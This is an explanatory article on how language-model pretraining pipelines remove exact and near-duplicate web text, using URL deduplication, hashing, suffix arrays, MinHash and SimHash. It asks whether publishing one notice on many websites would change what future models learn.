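# Near-duplicate removal and the limited payoff of publishing the same text many times

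## How web text reaches a model, and the argument about copies

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of its development. The developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions slightly. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls pretraining the core stage, in which a model acquires general knowledge and its basic capabilities. Later stages use much less text and teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

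Language models process text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. English has roughly four tokens for every three words, so a 200-word notice is about 270 tokens long. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 486 tokens per document in C4, a cleaned collection of 360 million web pages that Google built in 2019. Developers also measure whole collections in tokens. JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, pretrained a mid-sized model on 20.7 trillion tokens, according to its technical report *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026).

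### Common Crawl and its snapshots

Much of this text begins as web pages, and the usual public source of these is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. Its crawler, a program that fetches and saves web pages, has been collecting them since 2008, and anyone can download the archive for free. Common Crawl's *About* page cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. The large AI companies also run their own crawlers but publish far less about them. Outsiders therefore learn how training text is prepared mostly from open projects and from technical reports such as JD.com's.

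Common Crawl releases a new snapshot of web pages about once a month. The August 2026 snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, all captured within two weeks. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* that only 0.7 billion of those pages came from addresses the crawler had never visited before. The other two-thirds came from addresses it had already visited. A page that stays online can therefore appear in many snapshots, and a developer who combines several years of them may hold dozens of copies of a text published once.

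The crawler does not capture every page that is online. It gives priority to sites near the centre of the web's network of links, and it skips pages that site owners have blocked it from crawling.

### From web page to training text

The snapshot goes through a pipeline, a fixed series of processing steps, before the training run. Companies differ in the details, but the order in JD.com's report is common.

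First, a text extraction program tries to keep only the main text of each saved web page and remove the code, menus and advertising. The text extracted from one page is called a document, and most pipelines keep or drop documents whole. Next, rule-based filters discard documents that come from blocked addresses, are in languages the developer does not want, or repeat themselves too much. Deduplication then finds repeated text in the collection and removes all or most of the copies. JD.com's engineers compared documents by their shared wording, grouped the matching ones into duplicate clusters, and kept one document from each cluster. Smaller language models then scored the remaining documents for factual accuracy, coherence, density of information and several other qualities, and the engineers kept only those with high overall scores.

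The last decision before training is weighting, which sets how much of each kind of text to use and when. JD.com divided pretraining into four phases. The first used broad, varied text, the second raised the share of code and mathematics, the third drew more than 60% of its tokens from synthetic text (text that other models had written or rewritten), and the fourth used long documents. Weighting can bring back the repetition that removing copies eliminated. Each time a model trains on a text is an exposure, and a developer who favours a source may train on it several times. Even a document with no copies left gets two exposures when the developer makes two passes over the collection, as Lee and colleagues roughly did in their experiments.

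Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, ran a similar pipeline over twelve years of Common Crawl snapshots, from 2013 to 2024. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, give the number of documents left after each of the early steps:

| Step | Documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Raw documents | 184.9 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 41.4 billion |
| Blocking of spam and adult addresses | 39.1 billion |
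| Rule-based filters | 34.2 billion |
| Model-based quality filters | 23.2 billion |

Removing exact duplicates (here, whole documents identical to another) cut the collection by almost 78%. Much of what was removed was probably repeat captures of unchanged pages. The next three filters together removed about an eighth as many documents as that step did. Near-duplicates, which share most of their wording with another document without being identical to it, still remained. Meituan's engineers looked for those afterwards, then sampled a final English collection of 2 trillion tokens. They therefore ordered their steps a little differently from JD.com, with the crudest kind of deduplication near the start and the finer kinds near the end.

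Developers remove repeated text because it wastes computing time. Wang and colleagues add that it can damage a model's performance out of proportion to its volume. Lee and colleagues were also concerned about models that reproduce their training text, sometimes including personal details. Developers seldom remove duplicates to counter influence campaigns.

### Why the web is full of copies

Near-duplicates were a problem for search engines long before language models, because nobody wants ten versions of one page in a list of results. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from ClueWeb09, a web crawl that researchers use to test search methods. Assessors had marked 47 documents as relevant to one test query, and 40 of them were near-duplicates of the same Wikipedia article. Mirrors, copies of a site or page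 kept at another address, produce this kind of repetition.

News also produces near-duplicates. Agencies sell one story to many outlets, and Alonso, Fetterly and Manasse (2013) describe how the outlets add their own headlines and captions, and sometimes a few lines of local interest. Lee and colleagues found two versions of one report that were identical except that one began with the name of a town and the other with the initials of the Associated Press. Press releases spread the same way, except that the sender wants the text reprinted and charges nothing for it.

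Templates produce the most extreme duplicate counts. A travel site may generate a page for every pair of cities it serves, changing only the place names and dates. The largest cluster of near-duplicates that Lee and colleagues found in C4 had 250,933 documents, and one 61-word sentence about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) mentions a drop-down menu of the months of the year that appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl. Li and colleagues describe clusters of tax and salary calculators with one page for each jurisdiction.

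Other copies differ from their originals. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) lists abridgement, news aggregators, plagiarism, machine translation and errors in scanned text among the causes. A scientific paper may exist as both a preprint and a slightly edited journal version. In *LSHBloom*, Khan, Underwood and colleagues (2025) point out that even an unchanged paper yields somewhat different text when one program reads it from a PDF and another from a web page. Some networks of sites mainly repost articles from elsewhere, for advertising income or propaganda.

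Most of this repetition is boilerplate and advertising. Wang and colleagues grouped repeated lines and sentences by how often they occurred and read samples from each group. The most frequent were mainly page templates, navigation menus, copyright statements and advertisements. The less frequent included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted material. Judged by count alone, a text that appears 1,000 times is more like a copyright statement than a quotation.

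Khan and colleagues report that 14% to 52% of records in large web collections such as Common Crawl are near-duplicates, citing *CopyCat* (2021), an earlier paper from Fröbe's group. *CopyCat* gives that range across four crawls: ClueWeb09, its successor ClueWeb12, and two Common Crawl snapshots. Webis, the research network that distributes the data, dates the snapshots to 2015 and 2017. Neither end of the range necessarily describes Common Crawl, and the newer snapshot is now almost ten years old.

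*CopyCat* reduced each document to a fingerprint of 64 bits (ones and zeros) and treated two documents as near-duplicates when their fingerprints differed in at most three bits. A looser or stricter rule would give a different percentage of near-duplicates, and Fröbe and colleagues note that no universal definition exists. Still, the studies they cite from the early 2000s found that about 30% of web pages were near-duplicates, which falls within the range.

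These shares are for a single crawl, so they leave out pages that reappear month after month. That is why Meituan's pipeline, which pooled twelve years of snapshots, could lose far more than half of its documents to exact duplicates alone.

### A notice on 1,000 websites

Suppose that the tourist board of Lake Tessary, an invented lake, writes a 200-word notice saying that the water is safe for swimming, and 1,000 websites post it. The wording is identical on every site, but each adds its own menu, headline and date. Suppose also that 1,000 other web pages make the same claim in their own words, such as a swimmer's blog post, a local newspaper item, a reply on a travel forum and a school's advice to parents. If these pages are about as long as the notice, each set contains about 270,000 tokens. In a collection the size of JD.com's, each set would make up one part in 77 million.

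According to a common argument, the board's notice will do little to influence future models, however many sites carry it, while the varied pages may do a good deal more. The argument has three premises:

1. Pipelines remove most copies before training.
2. The copies that remain add little of what a publisher wants.
3. Differently worded texts escape removal and teach the claim better.

The premise that most copies are removed is about engineering, and it can largely be checked against published pipelines. But "most" is imprecise. If 99% of the 1,000 copies are removed, ten remain, which may or may not be a trivial number. How many are removed also depends on what a pipeline treats as the same text when each site surrounds the notice with different menus and headlines, and on whether it compares documents across snapshots or only within each one. A crawler that reached all 1,000 sites every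 month would save the notice 12,000 times in a year.

Only training experiments can show whether the copies that survive deduplication add anything to what a model learns. Ideally, researchers would vary the number of exposures and hold everything else fixed. The premise that surviving copies add little doesn't depend on the premise about removal. Hundreds of copies could get through, and the model could still gain almost nothing after the first few.

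The premise about differently worded texts makes two claims, that they escape deduplication and that a model learns better from them, and either could be true without the other. Varied pages might pass deduplication, yet the model might learn no better from them than from the notice. Or it might learn better from them, but a quality filter or a method that compares documents by meaning might still remove them. Lee and colleagues give part of the reasoning for the first claim when they observe that people seldom express an idea in identical words unless one text derives from the other or both quote a common source. Identical wording is therefore good evidence of copying. A thousand differently worded pages lack that evidence, so they look like the work of a thousand people who agree, even if one person arranged them all.

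Much also turns on what the publisher wants. The tourist board might want word-for-word recall, so that a model which meets the opening of the notice can reproduce the rest. It might want knowledge of a claim: a user asks about Lake Tessary, and the model reports, in whatever words, that the board calls the water safe. Or it might want a change in what the model believes or does, so that the model treats the lake as safe, says so without naming the board, and recommends it to a family planning a swim. ("Believes" is shorthand here for a consistent pattern in a model's answers and actions.)

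A model could meet any of these aims without meeting the others. It might recite the notice but still advise the family to stay out of the water. It might also know what the board claims but give more weight to a laboratory's report on bacteria. Counting the passages a model recites therefore reveals little about the advice it gives, and a premise that holds for recall may not hold for belief.

All three aims concern training, which changes the model and so affects its answers even when it has no access to the web. Retrieval is a separate route in which a chatbot fetches web pages while answering, so a single page can affect the reply even if it wasn't in the training text.

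## Exact copies: the same address, the same page, the same passage

A crawler may save one page many times, two addresses may hold the same text, or two otherwise different documents may share a passage. Pipelines use a different tool to find each kind of exact duplicate, and the tools give very different results on the 1,000 copies of the Lake Tessary notice.

### One version per address

URL deduplication groups saved pages by web address and keeps one version from each group, without comparing their text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on a family of models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, describes keeping the most recent version of the page at each address across the whole dataset.

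URL deduplication removes repeat captures of the same address, which would reduce a year's 12,000 captures of the notice to 1,000. It does this even when a page has changed between visits, so if a site replaces the notice with a warning about bacteria, only the warning stays. It cannot reduce the count below 1,000, because every site has its own address.

It also fails when a single site serves one article at several addresses. Several of the news hosts where Lee and colleagues found the highest shares of near-duplicates have names that suggest a mobile or test version of a larger site. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 26 crawls of German university websites from 2012 to 2025. When a text appeared in a crawl, it appeared there more than once 31% of the time, either because the crawler had fetched the page repeatedly or because different addresses had served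 the same text.

### Hashes of whole documents

To find the same text at two addresses, a pipeline has to compare the texts themselves. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so the pipeline computes a hash for each document and keeps one document per hash. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. Identical texts always have the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. A 128-bit hash has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so in a collection of 40 billion documents the chance that any two different texts share a hash is about two in a billion billion.

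Hashing also makes the work easy to divide among computers. *CORTEX* (2026), a method for organising web-scale collections, assigns each document to a bucket by the remainder when its hash is divided by the number of buckets. Identical texts have identical hashes, so they land in the same bucket, and checking each bucket separately finds every identical copy.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. The hashing step reduced 38.7 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots to 12.8 billion. Comparing documents within each snapshot removed 24% of the starting collection, and comparing across snapshots removed another 43%. Most of the identical copies were therefore in different snapshots, as one would expect if they were mainly pages that had stayed online. In the German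 archive, the same step reduced 786 million documents to 111 million. Idahl's team recorded every address and crawl where each text had appeared, so later users can still see how often it recurred.

A whole-document hash changes if any character changes. If text extraction leaves each site's own headline and date attached to the Lake Tessary notice, the 1,000 documents have 1,000 different hashes and exact deduplication keeps them all. Some pipelines first remove trivial differences. *CORTEX* standardises spacing and alternative encodings of the same character before hashing, and strips out invisible characters, but this doesn't help with a new headline. *FOLD* (2026), a paper on deduplicating collections that keep growing, lists edits, formatting changes, boilerplate and reordering among the things that can stop exact matching from catching two documents that share most of their wording.

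Identical copies of a file can fail to match because text recognition may produce different text from each. Idahl and colleagues downloaded a sample of their archived PDFs again in August 2026 and ran the same text-recognition program on them. When the new file was byte-for-byte identical to the archived one, the program reproduced the stored text exactly in only 36% of cases.

*Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared exact matching with MinHash, which estimates shared wording, on 13,197 real user prompts to a chatbot. Exact matching marked 5.81% as duplicates and MinHash marked 31.32%, which suggests how much exact matching can miss. Prompts are much shorter than most web pages, so the ratio may be different for web pages.

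### Lines, paragraphs and Bloom filters

One remedy is to hash smaller pieces, so that a new headline changes only its own hash. When Google's engineers built C4, they hashed every paragraph and removed those whose hash had already occurred.

Meta's engineers divided the Llama 3 web data into groups of 30 million documents and removed any line that appeared more than six times within a group. In samples of the removed text, they found leftover menus and cookie warnings, but also good text that appeared often. They kept the rule because it strongly improved their test results.

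How much of the notice such a rule removes depends partly on the size of the collection. If all 1,000 copies reach this step and are scattered at random through 3 billion documents, each group of 30 million holds about ten copies, and the rule removes most of the notice's lines. In a collection of 9 billion documents, each group holds about three copies, and most of the lines stay.

A pipeline that hashes lines or paragraphs has to store a very large number of hashes. A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, saves memory by allowing a small rate of error. It is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add an item, the program applies several hash functions to it, each giving a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To check a new item, the program computes its positions in the same way and looks at the bits there. If any of them is still zero,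 the item is certainly new. If all of them are one, the program treats the item as a repeat, though other items may have set those bits.

A Bloom filter never misses an exact repeat but sometimes discards a new item. With *n* items, *m* bits and *k* hash functions, the false-positive rate is roughly (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*. Ten bits per item and seven hash functions give a rate of about 0.8%. For the 38.7 billion documents of Olmo 3, this filter would need about 48 gigabytes, compared with about 620 gigabytes for a full list of 128-bit hashes.

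RealNews, a 2019 collection of 31 million news articles from Common Crawl, was deduplicated with a crude use of a Bloom filter. Only the first 100 characters of each article were hashed, and any article whose opening matched an earlier one was dropped. Lee and colleagues found a Reuters report on motorcycles that had got through twice. One copy opened with the story and the other with a photo caption, so their first 100 characters differed.

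### Finding a repeated passage wherever it starts

Lines, paragraphs and openings have fixed boundaries. Lee and colleagues used a suffix array to find repeated passages wherever they began and ended.

They first joined all the documents in a dataset into one enormous sequence. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the sequence, so there are as many suffixes as positions. The program sorts all the suffixes alphabetically and stores the sorted list of their starting positions. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the word "banana", whose six suffixes sort as follows:

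| Starting position | Suffix | Beginning shared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | |
| 4 | ana | a |
| 2 | anana | ana |
| 1 | banana | none |
| 5 | na | none |
| 3 | nana | na |

The suffix array is the left-hand column: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Sorting puts suffixes that begin alike next to each other, as in a dictionary. The program can then find every repeat by going down the list once and comparing each suffix with the next. In "banana" the longest shared beginning is "ana", which occurs at positions 2 and 4.

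In a real dataset, the program recorded neighbouring suffixes that shared at least 50 tokens. Lee and colleagues then deleted the repeated passage from one of the two documents and kept the rest of that document. C4 contains more than 60 million billion pairs of documents, but the scan doesn't compare every pair, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. On one large machine, building the suffix array for C4 took less than 12 hours and removing the repeats took less than an hour.

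Lee and colleagues chose the 50-token threshold after measuring how likely a run of tokens of each length was to appear again elsewhere in the dataset. Very short runs matched all the time, because people reuse ordinary phrases, but the probability stopped falling steeply at around ten tokens. They then read a sample of 25-token matches, found no coincidences, and doubled that length to leave a wide margin of safety. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, so a slogan is too short to count as a repeat, while the 270-token notice is more than five times the minimum length.

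The search found that 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews were in passages that occurred more than once, even though both datasets had already been deduplicated. The share was 2.76% in English Wikipedia articles, which had undergone almost no deduplication. Deleting the repeats shrank C4 by 6.7% and RealNews by 18.6%, slightly less than their shares of repeated text, presumably because one copy of each passage was kept.

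This search found the wedding-decoration sentence that occurs 61,036 times in C4. The repeated text starts mid-sentence, with the words "by combining fantastic ideas". The text just before it evidently varied from page to page, which would have given each paragraph a different hash. Other finds ranged from a desktop wallpaper blurb (40,340 occurrences) to a self-help author's biography (five).

Exact matching can miss near-duplicates even when the matching passages can start anywhere. Lee and colleagues also ran a near-duplicate method on C4, and 23% of the documents it removed contained no 50-token match. Pages built from the same template may share no run that long if a name or date changes every few words.

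### Press releases, quotations and legal notices

The three methods disagree most about documents that are partly copied and partly original:

| Document | One version per address | Hash of the whole document | 50-token matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same page, unchanged, a month later | Removes the older capture | Removes one capture | Removes the repeated text |
| The notice on another site, under a new headline | Keeps it | Keeps it | Removes the notice, keeps the headline |
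| An original article that quotes 60 words of the notice | Keeps it | Keeps it | Removes the quotation, keeps the article |
| The same claim in other words | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

A press release under a new headline is the easiest of these cases to judge. The body is a copy, and matching by passage removes only the body.

A quotation is harder, because the article around it may be a detailed criticism of the notice. If the quotation is deleted, the model trains on the criticism without the words being criticized. Lee and colleagues raise a related worry that the method may delete just the attribution and leave the content, because statements of who said something often recur across documents. Suppose that many articles about Lake Tessary are worded differently but end with the same 40-word paragraph naming the tourist board as their source. Removing that paragraph from most of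 them would leave articles that call the water safe without naming the source.

Legal notices are repeated for reasons unrelated to persuasion. One passage in C4 inviting copyright owners to request the removal of their images occurs 48 times. A pipeline loses little by deleting such text. But exact matching cannot distinguish a copyright notice from a notice about safe swimming, since both are long, identical passages on otherwise unrelated pages. The length of a repeated passage gives some indication of what it is. Wang and colleagues sampled repeated passages of different lengths and found that the long ones were more often page templates, fixed disclaimers or large copied passages, while the short ones included titles and common phrases that different writers may have written independently.

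### When copies sit in different shards

Lee and colleagues built the suffix array for C4 in parts, then merged them into a single sorted list so the program could compare every passage with every other. This takes a lot of computing resources for larger collections. The web text for Olmo 3, for example, was still 36.5 terabytes after deduplication, about 100 times the size of C4. Engineers therefore usually divide a large collection into shards and build a separate suffix array for each, without merging them.

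For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 56 or 57 shards (their report gives both numbers) and looked for repeats of at least 500 bytes, about 80 words of English. They also removed short stretches of original text between repeats, so a date that one site had inserted into the middle of the notice could disappear along with the text around it. The step removed 14% of the text.

Deduplicating each shard separately misses copies that are in different shards. *CORTEX* avoids this problem because its hashes send identical documents to the same bucket. A suffix array can't group documents this way, because a repeated passage can begin anywhere in a document and it isn't clear in advance which documents to put together.

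Wang and colleagues worked out what this does to a repeated passage. In their simplified model, each of *C* copies falls at random into one of *N* shards. The pipeline deletes the passage from any shard that holds two or more copies and leaves it alone in a shard that holds only one. The expected number of survivors is then

*C* × (1 − 1/*N*)^(*C* − 1).

If a pipeline divides documents at random into 50 shards and deletes every copy of a passage that shares a shard with another copy, about eight copies of a passage that occurs ten times will remain, but practically none of one that occurs 1,000 times. If the pipeline instead leaves one copy in every shard, the 1,000 copies become 50. The result depends on the number of shards, which engineers may choose to suit their computers, and on whether they group documents at random or by source.

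Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent use hashes to count repeats across the whole collection, wherever the documents are stored. Their program cuts each document at paragraph breaks, line breaks and the ends of sentences. It joins any piece shorter than 32 characters to the text that follows, so that a short title or a list marker doesn't count as a repeat by itself. In ordinary prose, it then replaces numbers, including dates and prices, with a placeholder. It hashes each piece and counts how often each hash occurs. A separate rule sets how many copies to keep, based on that count and the length of the piece.

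The placeholders let the program group pages from one template even when their dates differ, but they can also make it group statements that differ in substance. If two reports on Lake Tessary had the same wording but different bacteria counts, the program would treat them as copies, and the pipeline might delete either one. The program uses the placeholders only for matching, so the remaining report keeps its own figures.

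Wang and colleagues counted this way in a collection from which they had already removed near-duplicate documents. When they divided the text into lines, those that occurred only once made up 54.2% of it. When they divided it into sentences instead, the share was 42.9%. Roughly half of the text therefore still consisted of pieces that occurred at least twice. These shares are not comparable with the 7.18% for C4, because a line or sentence can be far shorter than 50 tokens and the placeholders create additional matches.

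Because the boundaries are fixed, the program finds a repeat only if the whole piece matches, a weakness that suffix arrays avoid. If a journalist quotes one sentence of the notice inside a longer sentence, the program hashes the longer sentence and misses the quotation.

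## Near copies: measuring shared wording with MinHash

Exact matching misses near-duplicates, such as template pages that differ in names and dates. To find them, pipelines measure how much wording two documents share and treat the pair as near-duplicates if the overlap is high enough. The usual method is MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997. Khan and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers used it.

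### Shingles and Jaccard similarity

MinHash compares documents by their shingles, which are short runs of consecutive words. Lee and colleagues used five-word shingles, as did Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) in *The FineWeb Datasets*. The paper describes a public collection of 15 trillion tokens that the company Hugging Face built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

A five-word shingle can start at any word with at least four words after it. A 200-word text therefore has 196 shingles, and the eight-word sentence "The lake is safe for swimming this summer" has four. If another site ends the sentence with "this year" instead, three of the four stay the same.

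Jaccard similarity, written *s*, is the number of shingles two documents share divided by the number of distinct shingles that appear in either. The two sentences share three shingles and have five distinct shingles between them, so *s* = 3/5 = 0.6. The value ranges from 0, when two documents share no shingles, to 1, when they have exactly the same shingles.

The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* describes this as turning a problem about texts into a problem about sets. A set doesn't record how often a shingle occurs or where, so a page that prints the Lake Tessary notice twice has a similarity of 0.98 with a page that prints it once. A difference in length has a much larger effect. If a 2,000-word newsletter reprints the whole 200-word notice, *s* between the two is only about 0.1, because the newsletter has ten times as many shingles. Jaccard similarity compares whole documents,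 so it can be low even when one contains the other.

Pipelines also differ in what they count as a word, so a similarity of 0.8 in one is not quite equivalent to 0.8 in another. Lee and colleagues split the text at spaces, which makes "swimming" and "swimming," different words. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes shingles made of tokens.

### Why the smallest hash measures similarity

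Comparing full sets of shingles is slow, so MinHash replaces each set with a short list of numbers. To get each number, the program runs every shingle in a document through a hash function and keeps only the smallest result, the minimum hash. The chance that two documents have the same minimum hash equals their Jaccard similarity.

The two sentences about the lake show why. This table gives their five distinct shingles, with invented hashes from two different hash functions:

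| Shingle | Which sentence | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lake is safe for | both | 62 | 71 |
| lake is safe for swimming | both | 17 | 48 |
| is safe for swimming this | both | 85 | 33 |
| safe for swimming this summer | "summer" only | 40 | 12 |
| safe for swimming this year | "year" only | 91 | 56 |

With function 1, the smallest of the five hashes is 17. It comes from a shingle that both sentences contain, so both have 17 as their minimum hash. With function 2, the minimums differ. The smallest hash is 12, which comes from a shingle that only the "summer" sentence contains, and the minimum for the "year" sentence is 33.

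A good hash function produces results that look random, so each of the five shingles is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The minimums agree exactly when the shingle with the smallest hash is one of the three shared ones, so the chance of agreement is 3/5, which is the Jaccard similarity. The same reasoning works for documents of any length.

With one hash function, two documents' minimum hashes either match or don't, so the program repeats the process with many functions and stores the list of minimum hashes as each document's signature. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates *s*. Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions, which gives a typical error of about 0.04 at *s* = 0.8. Lee and colleagues used 9,000, which reduces the error to about 0.004. Every signature has the same length, however long the document is.

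### Bands

Signatures make each comparison faster but don't reduce the number of comparisons. In a Stanford lecture on mining large datasets, Leskovec (2025) calculates that a million documents form about 500 billion pairs, which would take more than five days to compare at a million comparisons per second, and that ten million documents would take over a year. At the same speed, a billion documents would take about 16,000 years.

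Banding avoids almost all of these comparisons. The program divides each signature into *n* bands of *k* hashes. For each band, it groups documents whose *k* hashes are all the same. Two documents match if they share a group in at least one band, so the program never has to compare a pair that shares no group.

The chance of a match follows from *s* in a few steps:

- The two documents agree on any one hash with probability *s*.
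- They agree on all *k* hashes in a band with probability *s*^*k*.
- They disagree somewhere in that band with probability 1 − *s*^*k*.
- They disagree somewhere in every one of the *n* bands with probability (1 − *s*^*k*)^*n*.
- They match in at least one band with probability 1 − (1 − *s*^*k*)^*n*.

Papers use different letters in this formula. Lee and colleagues use *b* for the number of hashes in a band, while Khan and colleagues use it for the number of bands. Here *k* is always the number of hashes per band and *n* is the number of bands.

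Raising *k* makes each band less likely to match, while raising *n* gives each pair more chances to match. Together, they keep the probability of a match near zero for dissimilar documents, then make it rise steeply with similarity and level off near one. The steep rise is around *s* = (1/*n*)^(1/*k*), where a pair has roughly a 63% chance of matching.

### Two settings compared

Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 hashes, and so, according to Penedo and colleagues, did RefinedWeb. FineWeb used 14 bands of eight. The steep part of the curve is in nearly the same place for both settings, at about 0.74 and 0.72, but it is much steeper for the larger signature:

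| Jaccard similarity *s* | Lee and colleagues (*k* = 20, *n* = 450) | FineWeb (*k* = 8, *n* = 14) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 5.3% |
| 0.75 | 76.0% | 77.2% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 92.4% |

FineWeb's setting misses about one pair in 13 at *s* = 0.8 and matches about one pair in 19 at *s* = 0.5, where the larger signature matches almost none. But it needs only about an eightieth as many hashes, and Penedo and colleagues judged that using less computing and storage made up for the extra uncertainty.

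FineWeb also accepts a match as final, while Lee and colleagues treat it as a candidate and then check the actual documents. According to their appendix, they compute the true Jaccard similarity and then the edit similarity, and both have to be above 0.8. To get the edit similarity, they count the token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other, divide by the length of the longer document, and subtract the result from one. This extra check catches differences that don't show up in a set of shingles. For example, the page that prints the notice twice has a Jaccard similarity of 0.98 with the single notice, but an edit similarity of only 0.5.

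The figures at *s* = 0.75 are similar, but with these checks FineWeb would treat 77% of such pairs as duplicates, while Lee and colleagues would treat none that way.

Suppose one website reprints the 200-word notice but changes four widely spaced words. Each changed word belongs to five shingles, so 20 of the 196 shingles change and 176 stay the same. The two versions have 216 distinct shingles between them, so *s* = 176/216, or about 0.81. FineWeb's setting would match them with 95% probability. Lee and colleagues' setting would almost certainly match them too, and the pair would pass both checks, since its edit similarity is 0.98.

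Lee and colleagues' published examples suggest a more lenient rule than the one they describe. One pair from C4 consists of two short flight advertisements that are identical except for the countries, airports, month and number of flights a week. Their edit similarity is about 0.81, but they share only 19 of their 66 distinct five-word shingles. This gives a Jaccard similarity of about 0.29, far too low for the stated check. A chain of intermediate pages may have linked the two, or the program may have differed from its description, so we can't reliably predict from the published settings how the program would treat short pages that differ mainly in names.

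### How many known copies it finds

The formula gives the chance of a match at each level of similarity, but not how similar real copies are. Khan and colleagues tested this on scientific papers, using a collection in which they knew which documents were duplicates. They made the copies by extracting the same paper's text with different programs and by cutting off part of the text at random. They tuned each detection method on 24,000 documents, then ran it on sets of 50,000 in which between 10% and 90% of the documents were duplicates.

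MinHash, tuned on the same kind of data it was tested on, found between 70% and 90% of the duplicates, with few false alarms. Methods that looked for identical paragraphs did much worse, and one of them found fewer than 40%. Two other methods checked how many of a document's word sequences had already appeared anywhere in the collection. They found more duplicates than MinHash but also marked more originals as duplicates.

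The best MinHash settings, a similarity threshold of 0.5 and single words instead of longer shingles, also differed from those of the large pipelines. The truncated copies probably explain part of this. If a document loses half its text, its Jaccard similarity with the original falls to about 0.5, even though every remaining word is copied. A threshold of 0.75 or 0.8 would miss most such copies. Web pages have other kinds of damage and far more boilerplate, so a threshold of 0.5 might cause many more false matches among them.

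### Clusters and chains

MinHash finds matching pairs, but a pipeline has to decide what to keep from a whole group. Lee et al. and Penedo et al. both treat documents as points in a graph and draw a line between each matching pair. Each connected component of the graph becomes a duplicate cluster, so any two documents linked by a chain of matches end up in the same cluster. FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster.

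A cluster can therefore contain documents that don't match each other. If A matches C and B matches C, all three are in one cluster, even if A and B have little in common. Suppose five websites copy the notice, each from the one before, and each changes four more isolated words. Every copy has a similarity of 0.81 with the version it was copied from, so each of these pairs has a 95% chance of matching. The fifth copy differs from the original by 20 words, and their similarity is only 0.32. Compared directly, the two would match less than 0.2% of the time. But all five pairs match roughly three times in four, which puts the original and the fifth copy in the same cluster.

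Here the chain gives a sensible result, because all the versions come from one notice. Chains do more harm when pages share boilerplate. If thousands of forum pages each contain a short, original post and the same long set of rules, the rules could link many of the pages into one cluster. A pipeline that keeps only one document per cluster would then discard all the other posts in it.

*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026), a deduplication system from the American company Zyphra, avoids connected components for this reason. For each band, it keeps the earliest document in every group and marks the rest for removal. Suppose C matches both A and B, but A and B don't match each other. If A and B come first, the program removes only C. If C comes first, it removes A and B. This method uses little memory and limits the damage from chains, but the result depends on the order in which documents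 arrive.

Another remedy is to check the clusters afterwards. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1.6-terabyte collection in 59 natural and programming languages that an international group of researchers assembled to train the model BLOOM. For the collection's computer code, the researchers found clusters with MinHash, then calculated the actual Jaccard similarities within each cluster to remove some of the false matches.

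Duplication varies widely between datasets. Using their clusters, Lee and colleagues identified 3.04% of the documents in C4 and 13.63% of those in RealNews as near-duplicates, compared with 0.39% of English Wikipedia articles. These shares are lower than the 14% to 52% that Fröbe and colleagues found in whole crawls, partly because the builders of C4 and RealNews had already removed many exact repeats. The two teams also defined near-duplicates differently.

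Most of the clusters in C4 (1.8 million) were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 documents each, including the one with 250,933. Those 280 clusters held at least 1.6 million of C4's roughly 11 million near-duplicates. The websites with the highest shares of near-duplicates in C4 tended to be shops with a templated page for each product, while in RealNews they were often sites that collect articles from elsewhere. A notice on 1,000 websites would form a much larger cluster than most in C4, but one far smaller than the largest.

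### SimHash and long documents

SimHash, which Moses Charikar described in 2002, compresses a document much further than MinHash does, to a single fingerprint of typically 64 bits. The program hashes each shingle to 64 bits, then sets each bit of the fingerprint to the value that most of the shingle hashes have in that position. Similar documents share most of their shingles, so their fingerprints usually differ in only a few positions. Fröbe and colleagues' *CopyCat* used fingerprints of this kind, with a limit of three differing bits.

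Laurençon and colleagues tried SimHash on the web text in ROOTS, with a limit of four bits. It marked about 0.7% of documents as near-duplicates on average, ranging from 0.07% to 2.7%. However, they found that some pairs of long documents had similar fingerprints but were not near-duplicates. They attributed this to SimHash working much like a word count that ignores order. Long documents in one language tend to have a similar mix of common words, whatever their topic.

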